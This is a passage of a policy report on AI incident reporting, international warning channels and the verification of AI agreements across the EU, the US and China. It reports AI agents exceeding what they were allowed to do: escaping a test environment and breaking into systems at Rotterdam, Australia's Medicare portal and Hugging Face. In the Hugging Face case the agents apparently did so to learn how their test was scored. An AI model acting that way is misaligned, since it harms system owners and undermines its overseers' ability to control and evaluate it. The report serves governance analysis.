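A better argument is that the Act already places duties on developers before release. They must notify the Commission during training or even earlier. The *General FAQ* adds that if the Commission rejects a developer's claim that its model poses no systemic risk, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. The duty to reduce systemic risks also covers risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If Article 2(8) exempted everything that happens before release, these provisions would have little effect. Bloomberg's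 sources seem to reason similarly when they describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Developers can reply that Article 2(8) covers "any" testing, and that a duty about development still makes sense if it applies only to models that later go on sale. This argument is strong for a model that never leaves the laboratory, but much weaker for one that the company released a few months after the escape. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

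Internal use may matter more than escapes, because companies now run their strongest models in-house for months before release. The *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it offers to others. An unreleased model that writes much of the code behind a commercial chatbot might qualify, though no court has considered this either.

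### The United States: access without a duty to report

No federal AI rule would require our developer to tell the US government about Rotterdam. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two such bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

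The United States had a partial reporting duty for about fifteen months. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

By October 2026 the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force was working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. This work did not require companies to report anything. As Lee and Hedlin point out, the task force is not a regulator, and its recommendations would have to become enforceable measures before they could bind companies.

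The federal government does have early access to some developers' models. On 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements date from 2024. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies. The agreements are voluntary, and Congress has never established CAISI in law.

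A US executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can access leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has one in practice. Also in June, the government switched off Anthropic's best models, which gives the company's competitors good reason to volunteer. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so other governments cannot find out which tests the Americans run or what happens to a model that does badly.

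Thirty days of access to a model would show CAISI much of what it can do, but not what it did in a particular incident, such as one in Rotterdam. Testers who receive no incident reports depend on the developer to volunteer that information.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main American law that requires such reports. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. Every three months, unless they agree another schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law is thus clearer than the EU's rules that reporting duties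 can apply before a model is sold.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Rotterdam is probably not reportable unless the agent deceived its developer in this way.

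Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The "trust" half of this is well developed. For the "verify" half, the law gives California no right to test a model or enter a laboratory, and Ziosi accepts that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (Two of the co-authors have since joined organisations at either end of the reporting line, Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.)

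The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days. A company that operates in all three states will in practice follow the shortest deadline.

### China: a pass mark for content

China's main rules concern what AI services tell the public. Since August 2023, companies offering people in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They apply through the CAC's provincial branch and cannot lawfully launch the service until the filing goes through.

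China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became the basis of a national standard. The company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

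The Chinese rule specifies both a test method and a threshold, which the European and American texts leave to the developer. But most of the 31 risks it covers concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and pornography, so a model could score 100 percent and still be highly capable of breaking into computer networks.

These rules, including officials' power to examine training data and algorithms, cover only services offered to the public in China. If our developer were in Hangzhou and still testing its agent, it would not have to report anything under them. General cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report larger incidents within one hour and most other operators within four hours. A few copied files would fall below the thresholds for reporting.

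Newer measures address frontier risk more directly. Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC has recently required controls on models' behaviour, traceability, safety tests, and safeguards against vulnerabilities and loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, covers some of the same ground, but it began in 2024 as guidance, which does not oblige companies to send the government anything. The CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, have also sent officials to laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia are working on a scheme that would sort models into green (publish freely), yellow (release in stages) and red (hold for review). If the CAC adopted a similar scheme, filing would depend on a model's dangerous abilities as well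 as on content.

Responsibility in China is split between the CAC, the planning commission, the industry ministry, the science ministry and others, and none of them has a specialised testing body like CAISI. According to Lee and Hedlin, many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Chinese regulators have the authority that expert testers in the United States lack, but they have trouble finding testers of their own.

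### Money and staff

Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and UK AISI's at almost $90 million. The British figure is consistent with the roughly £66 million a year that UK AISI is known to receive; the £100 million mentioned earlier was an initial sum. UK AISI therefore has about six times as much money as CAISI to test models that are mostly American.

American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, according to a Stanford count that Lee and Hedlin cite. If CAISI divided its whole budget among them, it could spend about $250,000 on each, less than the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lightest kind of audit. Many of the 59 are not frontier models and don't need an audit. But CAISI also has to write guidance, develop tests and pay its staff, so it cannot check much beyond what the five companies send it.

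The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Virkkunen's written answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* before enforcement began. AFP puts the number at around 125, but the official figure is the better one, and AFP's may be older. Neither total shows how many people work on frontier models. Virkkunen's answer put the AI safety unit at a little over 40 people. The Office sent safety questions to about ten companies, so the unit would have roughly four people for each company if they did nothing else. Benifei considers the Office's staffing nowhere near enough.

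The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists that advises the Office and can prompt a request for information, and a secure tool that employees of AI companies can use to report violations. The tool may help the Office more than ten additional officials would, because an employee at our developer could report Rotterdam on the first morning.

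Enforcement also depends on political willingness. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. According to Bloomberg, the planned proceedings could also escalate tensions with the United States.

### If another government asked tomorrow

Japan could ask the European Union, the United States and China whether any AI agent built by their companies or sold in their markets has escaped from a test this year, and whether they know of any model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

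The European Commission could say the most about the first question. It has had written answers from OpenAI and Anthropic since 24 November and can fine them for misleading ones. It could pass the confidential parts to a Japanese regulator under Article 78 if the two had a confidentiality arrangement. On the second question, it would have the developers' own reports, which signatories of the code must send it, but few findings of its own. It could order an evaluation, but the results would take months.

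Washington could answer the second question, about test results, better than the first, about escapes. CAISI has tested unreleased models from most of the leading laboratories, and in late 2024 it published joint tests with its British counterpart. In principle it can share results, but the terms the companies accepted, secrecy rules for anything related to weapon design, and politics can prevent it, as the British found in September. The federal government knows only what companies chose to disclose about escapes. California may know a little more. SB 53 lets its officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. Japan would have to wait for the anonymous yearly summary, which begins in 2027, or persuade Washington to ask California for the reports.

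Beijing could tell Japan which services had completed their filings, and that each had passed a test, though the test does not address either question. It could also summon the companies and demand answers by the evening, which neither of the other two could do. But its officials might not be able to judge the answers. A Chinese company would also have to be careful about replying to Tokyo directly, because the Data Security Law bars it from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The Chinese developers that received the AI Office's questions in August may already have had to consider whether that law covers their replies.

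## Channels for sharing reports among developers and governments

Japan would be better off if developers and governments shared reports without being asked. A developer whose AI agent had broken into a Japanese system could tell the Japanese government the same day, and a government that discovered a dangerous new AI capability could warn its neighbours. A few channels for such reports already exist, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to build another.

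The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that discussions of these channels tend to mix up. Information-sharing is an ongoing exchange of findings among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent problems. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority that a particular event has happened, usually as a law or agreement requires. Incident response is containing and recovering from an incident while it is still going on.

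A channel designed for one of these activities does the others badly. Engineers share warnings about problems they only partly understand because being wrong has few consequences, and they would share fewer if a warning could trigger a legal duty to report. A reporting rule needs a threshold, because an authority that receives reports of every anomaly will miss the serious ones. But the threshold excludes most near misses, from which other developers could learn a lot. An authority that receives a report on time may still have nobody who can act on it.

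The Forum's members presumably prefer sharing to reporting, and some of its advice reflects this. It recommends reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, because a hasty report may be wrong. That makes sense for an account of what caused an incident. But when someone else's agent has entered a computer system, the system's owner needs a warning at once, and one sentence is enough to start checking. A deadline of a few hours for the warning and another of a few weeks for the explanation would serve both purposes.

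### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* dates the breach to July and says OpenAI's models also got into systems controlled by the Canadian government. June seems more likely for the Medicare breach, since Fortune reported that most of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June.

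In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI told the European Commission before the incident became public later that month. In August, METR published an independent investigation, which found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Brussels heard within weeks, but Canberra heard only after about three months. One likely reason is that the Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers, on 2 August, while Australia had no comparable regulator. OpenAI also may not have known about the June breach until it went back through its records after Hugging Face, in which case it may have told Canberra fairly promptly. That would excuse OpenAI, but it would still show a flaw in the system. Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company learns of an incident,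 so a company can avoid missing them by not searching its records. A rule that sets a deadline should also require developers to search for incidents.

The late report also ruled out the other two activities. The warning came in September, too late for Australian officials to contain the June breach, and other developers lost a chance to check their own test environments before July. That chance might have helped Anthropic, whose models also got out of test environments. The Forum keeps its members' exchanges confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other members.

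### What counts as an incident

The OECD has done the most work on a common definition. In 2024 its experts proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. They defined a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries would cover the same things.

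The Medicare breach fits this definition awkwardly. If the agent exposed patients' records, it violated their rights and the event was an incident. If it got in and did nothing, the event was arguably only a hazard. Yet the Australian prime minister was angry about the breach even though he thought its effects were minor, which suggests that governments care about who got into their systems as well as how much damage followed.

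Whether an event crossed a border is a better test for when countries should warn each other than how much harm it did. States already use a similar test for nuclear accidents. A Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had announced anything. Within five months, states had adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a government to warn others of a nuclear accident if the release may cross a border and affect their safety. The United States and China both joined. An equivalent rule for AI would require a warning whenever an AI system enters a government or critical network in another country without permission, even if it does nothing there. Such a rule would catch some trivial cases, but a one-sentence notice takes little effort to send, and AI agents, unlike a damaged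 reactor, release no fallout that other countries could detect.

### The channels in use

The table sets out what passes through each channel, and whether it would have warned Canberra in June.

| Channel | From whom, to whom | What passes | Would Canberra have heard in June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement (March 2025) | Six companies, to each other | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | No, governments take no part |
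| OECD incident framework (2025) | Nobody in particular, until a government adopts it | A description of one incident | No, it is a form without a recipient |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (February 2025) | Organisations that volunteer, to the public | An account of how they manage risk | No, it covers procedures |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Ten companies and six countries | Alerts about serious incidents | Perhaps, but it sets no deadline |
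| US–China channel (agreed September 2026) | Two governments, to each other | Warnings of incidents, so far undefined | No |

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the three categories of information to be shared. Weaknesses include prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and data that corrupts its training. Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons, hacking or acting autonomously. The first two categories cover attacks on models. In the Hugging Face incident, models carried out the attack, so OpenAI could have shared it only as evidence of a capability, and the agreement would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that its agents were responsible.

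The Frontier Model Forum has deliberately kept this distance. It stated in slides for a NIST workshop that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, and in May it was still only exploring how to share information with governments. This seems reasonable, provided that someone else does the reporting. Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and the Chinese companies, do not receive the warnings, which is less reassuring, though the Forum hopes to admit more members.

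Some American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security threats. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies using this protection be required to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This requirement might help competition, but it would make shared warnings less useful. A developer that learns of a new way around its safeguards can fix the model on its own servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

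Organisations that use the Hiroshima framework answer questions on seven subjects, according to *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*: how they identify risks, test for them, reduce them, monitor systems after release, handle incidents, assign responsibility and label AI-generated content. The first filers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NEC. Nobody checks the answers against what the company does. The post, written from a business perspective, compares the reports to large banks' risk disclosures, but a bank that misstates its risks faces auditors, regulators and shareholder lawsuits.

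The framework is still useful to a small country, which can read how a company says it handles incidents before one occurs. It would be more useful if it included a question on whether any of the company's systems had entered someone else's without permission in the past year, and how long the company took to tell them. A company could still lie, but a false answer would be risky after the Medicare breach.

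Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company could therefore wait three months to tell a government about a breach and still keep that promise.

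### Proposals for earlier warning

All these channels carry reports of past events or known flaws. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, suggested that the British government also receive reports before models are trained. Developers would voluntarily send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" at least a month before training, then update it during training and before and after release. Each report would describe the company's evaluations and their results, along with the computing power it used, including how many chips, of what type, for how long, and where. Three people would run a pilot of the scheme.

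The government chose to test models itself instead of adopting the proposal. The week the proposal appeared, three leading laboratories promised Britain early access to their models, and the taskforce that took up the promise grew into UK AISI, which runs the tests. Testing was probably the better use of money, because a tester can find things that a company's report leaves out. But Mulani and Whittlestone had argued that access couldn't replace reports, for three reasons that still hold: the company may have run tests that the government can't, some facts about a model don't show in its behaviour, and a report can arrive before the model is finished.

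The argument for regular reports has since become stronger, because UK AISI had none to fall back on when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1. Training run reports would also have covered the models that companies use internally for months before release. The closest equivalent to the pilot in force today is the EU rule that developers must notify the European Commission of very large training runs. That rule covers computing power but not test results, which were the other half of the proposal.

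*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts, with the detail varying according to what each recipient needs. In a biological-weapons case, for example, the government might see the dangerous transcripts, rival developers the type of prompt that produced them, and outside biologists a summary they could assess without learning anything harmful.

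No government has adopted this whole scheme, though California's law partly resembles it, since state officials learn more than the public does. The state passes nothing on to rival developers, although they are the most likely to have the same flaw in their own models. They depend on the Forum for that information, so a company outside it may never learn of the flaw.

Banks solved a similar problem with an information-sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. A bank that suffers a cyberattack tells the centre, which can remove the bank's name and pass the warning to the other members. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discussed an AI version that would link the companies with national security agencies. It wanted both sides to share intelligence, because the government knows which foreign hackers are after model weights and the companies know who is misusing their models.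 As a cheaper alternative, CSET suggested that the Forum act as the agencies' point of contact.

A bipartisan group of senators proposed a centre for sharing reports among AI developers in 2024, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to set one up. But in October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force was still working out how the government should receive reports of AI incidents, which suggests that the centre was not yet doing the job. The centre would also protect its members' anonymity less well than the banks' equivalent does. Thousands of financial firms belong to that one, so an anonymous warning could have come from almost any of them. If only six developers belonged to the AI centre, each of the other five would have a good chance of guessing who sent a warning.

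### The line between Washington and Beijing

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for a hotline between the two governments a few weeks after their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent announced talks on a more ambitious "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by researchers at the think tank IAPS, argues instead for a light but formal way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents, as a fairly achievable goal. This is easier because it would not restrict anyone, while a protocol against proliferation would force both governments to restrict their own companies, including the Chinese ones that publish their models' weights.

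Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, and the United States proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust around the proposal, including American accusations that China steals AI technology. The presidents nonetheless agreed at their Washington summit that week to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump made clear that he would share little else, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

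The two governments had planned a further dialogue for November. In a speech that month, Sputnik reported, Bessent said the channel is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the two presidents reached their unwritten understanding on human control of military AI. As Bessent describes it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the understanding covers any "major military operation", which leaves open what happens in minor ones. The November developments therefore added a principle and an expectation that the two sides would exchange testing practices. Public accounts of the talks don't define an incident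 or identify the officials who would answer the line. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed before the summit, called these the real questions, and asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

Wu's examples need different treatment. The United States is very unlikely to call China to report that Chinese spies have stolen a model, and finance ministries already talk to each other about market crashes. But if an AI agent intrudes on another country's systems, a call could prevent a war, because the victim may mistake an accident for an attack.

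The value of such a call depends largely on its timing. Suppose an American agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power company, and Beijing puts the chance that it was an accident at 70 percent. If Washington explains that it was an accident only after Beijing complains, the explanation is almost worthless as evidence, because a real attacker would offer it too. If innocent governments would offer it 95 percent of the time and guilty ones 90 percent, Beijing's estimate rises only to 71 percent.

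A call that comes before Beijing has noticed anything is much more convincing, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to make it. If an innocent government manages to call in time half the time and a guilty one does so 2 percent of the time, a call raises Beijing's confidence that the caller is innocent to 98 percent. If no call comes, Beijing's confidence in that government's innocence falls to 54 percent. I made up these figures, but a wait like Canberra's would be dangerous between rivals with any plausible figures.

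A communication channel works only if both sides are willing to use it. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended several dialogues, including on unrelated subjects such as climate change, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

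Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from past talks. They find that the two countries can keep talking when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some use in it. Their model is the consultations in which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The precedent is mixed, because China cancelled those consultations too in 2022 and resumed them only in 2024. But regular meetings let officials get to know each other before a crisis.

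The AI talks are now part of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives the AI talks regular meetings but exposes them to disputes over tariffs and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The talks continued, but the warning line would be safer with its own staff and timetable. The two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, which might be a better place for the line.

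### What either government would have to say

Lee and Hedlin object that even if the line works well, neither government's own companies give it the information it would need to send. The United States has no law requiring developers to report incidents, and China could demand reports but has too few officials able to judge them.

A warning passes through several steps, and the least reliable one limits how often it arrives. Suppose a company notices an incident 80 percent of the time and tells its government 30 percent of the time, the government passes the news on 80 percent of the time, and the other government picks up 80 percent of the time. The warning then arrives in about 15 percent of cases. A perfect hotline between the governments would raise that to 19 percent, while a reporting duty that companies obeyed 90 percent of the time would raise it to 46 percent. Diplomats have so far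 put their effort into the hotline rather than a reporting duty, though these numbers are only guesses.

The objection is strongest for early warnings, which are also the most valuable, and weaker for questions. If Beijing found an unknown AI agent in a power company's systems and called to ask whether it was American, the White House could call a handful of companies and probably have an answer that day, without any new law. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information to Brussels in July, and they would have even more reason to help prevent a military crisis. The two governments could open the line before they fix their domestic rules, as long as they don't rely on it for early warnings.

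China's reporting rules would help Beijing ask about a foreign AI agent more than warn other governments about a Chinese one. The one-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure means Beijing would probably hear quickly about an American agent in a Chinese network. No such rule covers a Chinese developer whose unreleased agent got into an American network, so Washington might have to find the agent itself.

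Lee and Hedlin want each government to reform its own system. The United States should publish its framework for testing frontier models and make it binding, and auditors should answer to an industry body or an agency that selects and pays them. In China, the Cyberspace Administration could set the reporting rules while technical institutes develop the tests. Both governments could do these things without trusting each other. Political will is less certain, because Trump declared after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he might object to a mandatory reporting law on those grounds.

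Lee and Hedlin point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can see much less of how people use the model. If a criminal in a third country ran a Chinese open model that broke into an American hospital, the developer would have no records to search, and the Chinese government could truthfully say it knew nothing. The US government would then have to decide how much to believe it. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for sustained communication between the two countries. The case for it is even stronger when the developer has no records, because American investigators who had dealt with the same Chinese officials for years would have some basis for judging their answer.

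## Inspecting and verifying without full disclosure

If American investigators doubted a Chinese official's answer, they would want to see the evidence themselves, and Beijing would worry about what else they might see. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal verification scheme would show that a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have worked towards that ideal for decades, with mixed results.

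### What chemical and nuclear inspectors may see

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 can demand a "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty annex that sets out the procedure. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. The accused state and the inspectors can negotiate the boundary of the site, but the state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and log the vehicles that leave.

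Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, negotiating with their hosts over what they may see. The hosts may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. They may ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. They may limit the analysis of a chemical sample to checking for substances on the treaty's lists, so that the laboratory reports a banned chemical without learning the recipe of a legal one. In return, a host who hides something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is irrelevant, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

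No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a member determined to cheat. Even so, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) both propose copying the mechanism for AI.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the world learned how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear weapons programme. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which widened its inspectors' access. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, inspectors can access all buildings on a nuclear site at short notice, as well as research that involves no nuclear material. The notice is normally 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the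 site for another reason.

The protocol also provides for managed access. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department's analysis of the American version, lists protective measures that match the chemical ones almost word for word. But the American version also allows the United States to exclude any activity that it alone decides has direct significance for its national security, a right that states without nuclear weapons don't have.

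The national security exclusion does little harm in nuclear inspections, which exist mainly to check states that have promised not to build weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China would require checking the two leading AI powers themselves. If each could exclude whatever it considered important to national security, the agreement would cover only what each was willing to show.

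### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add them, until the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons that Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, presented in Geneva.

One reason was commercial secrecy. A biological plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and the ordinary arrangement of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. To protect this information, a company would have to cover a great deal, and inspectors might still infer it from what remained visible. Covering so much would also look suspicious, which a competitor could exploit. The American drug industry had lobbied against the protocol over trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation,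 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Mahley's other reason was that the inspections would find nothing. The chemicals used to make chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Governments could list those plants, and an unlisted one would raise questions. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be converted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often.

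Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country that opposed the draft, and a former Clinton official said that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because other states wanted to weaken the convention. For AI, which of Mahley's reasons applies matters more than who was to blame, since better covers could address the first reason but not the second.

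### Which case AI resembles

Training the largest models resembles chemical production in that governments could list the sites where it happens. It takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories, and buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Copying, adapting and using a finished model is more like biological work, because many ordinary computers can do it and nothing about the building would reveal it.

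AI secrets also resemble those in biology, but in one respect they are harder to protect. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole product, whereas seeing a fermentation tank doesn't give an inspector the drug. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The chemical weapons rules let inspectors check vehicles leaving a site, but not people on foot. At a data centre, the host would have to search the inspectors for drives, and the inspectors would have to monitor the network cables, because the host could use them to send a forbidden model abroad in the 108 hours before the inspectors got in.

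AI is easier to inspect than chemistry and biology in one respect, because a computer program can do some of the inspecting. Unlike a human inspector, who can't forget what she has seen, the program can examine a model's weights, report a single line and then erase itself.

### What each method detects

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which contains up to a hundred measures. The two most useful guides are *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, and the work of Baker and colleagues, who describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. The table lists these six layers and adds on-site inspection.

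| Method | What it could detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Programs and data that differ from those declared | A state breaks the chip's protection, or uses older chips without it |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The traffic is encrypted, or never leaves a tightly packed group of chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips that work longer or harder than the declared work needs | The margin of error is wide enough to hide a violation |
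| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | The inspectors don't know about the site, or can't tell what the chips are computing |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Few people know, or they are afraid |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that contradict the declarations | The staff lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | The agency is weak, or can't reveal its evidence |

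Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Data centres are harder to recognise when training is spread over many small sites, but the chips all pass through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

New chips could also report their locations. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

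The US Chip Security Act would require location tracking on exported chips. A House committee has passed it, and the Senate's defence bill included a version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export enforcement to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt. It describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as invasive only during setup.

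Inspectors could also check what chips are able to do together without looking at their code. Chips that jointly train a model must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that answer users send out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. At one megabyte a second, a group could send out far more text than its users could read, but a one-terabyte update would take about eleven and a half days. An inspector would need to check only the cabling. Newer training methods weaken this limit by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, so inspectors would need to tighten it over time.

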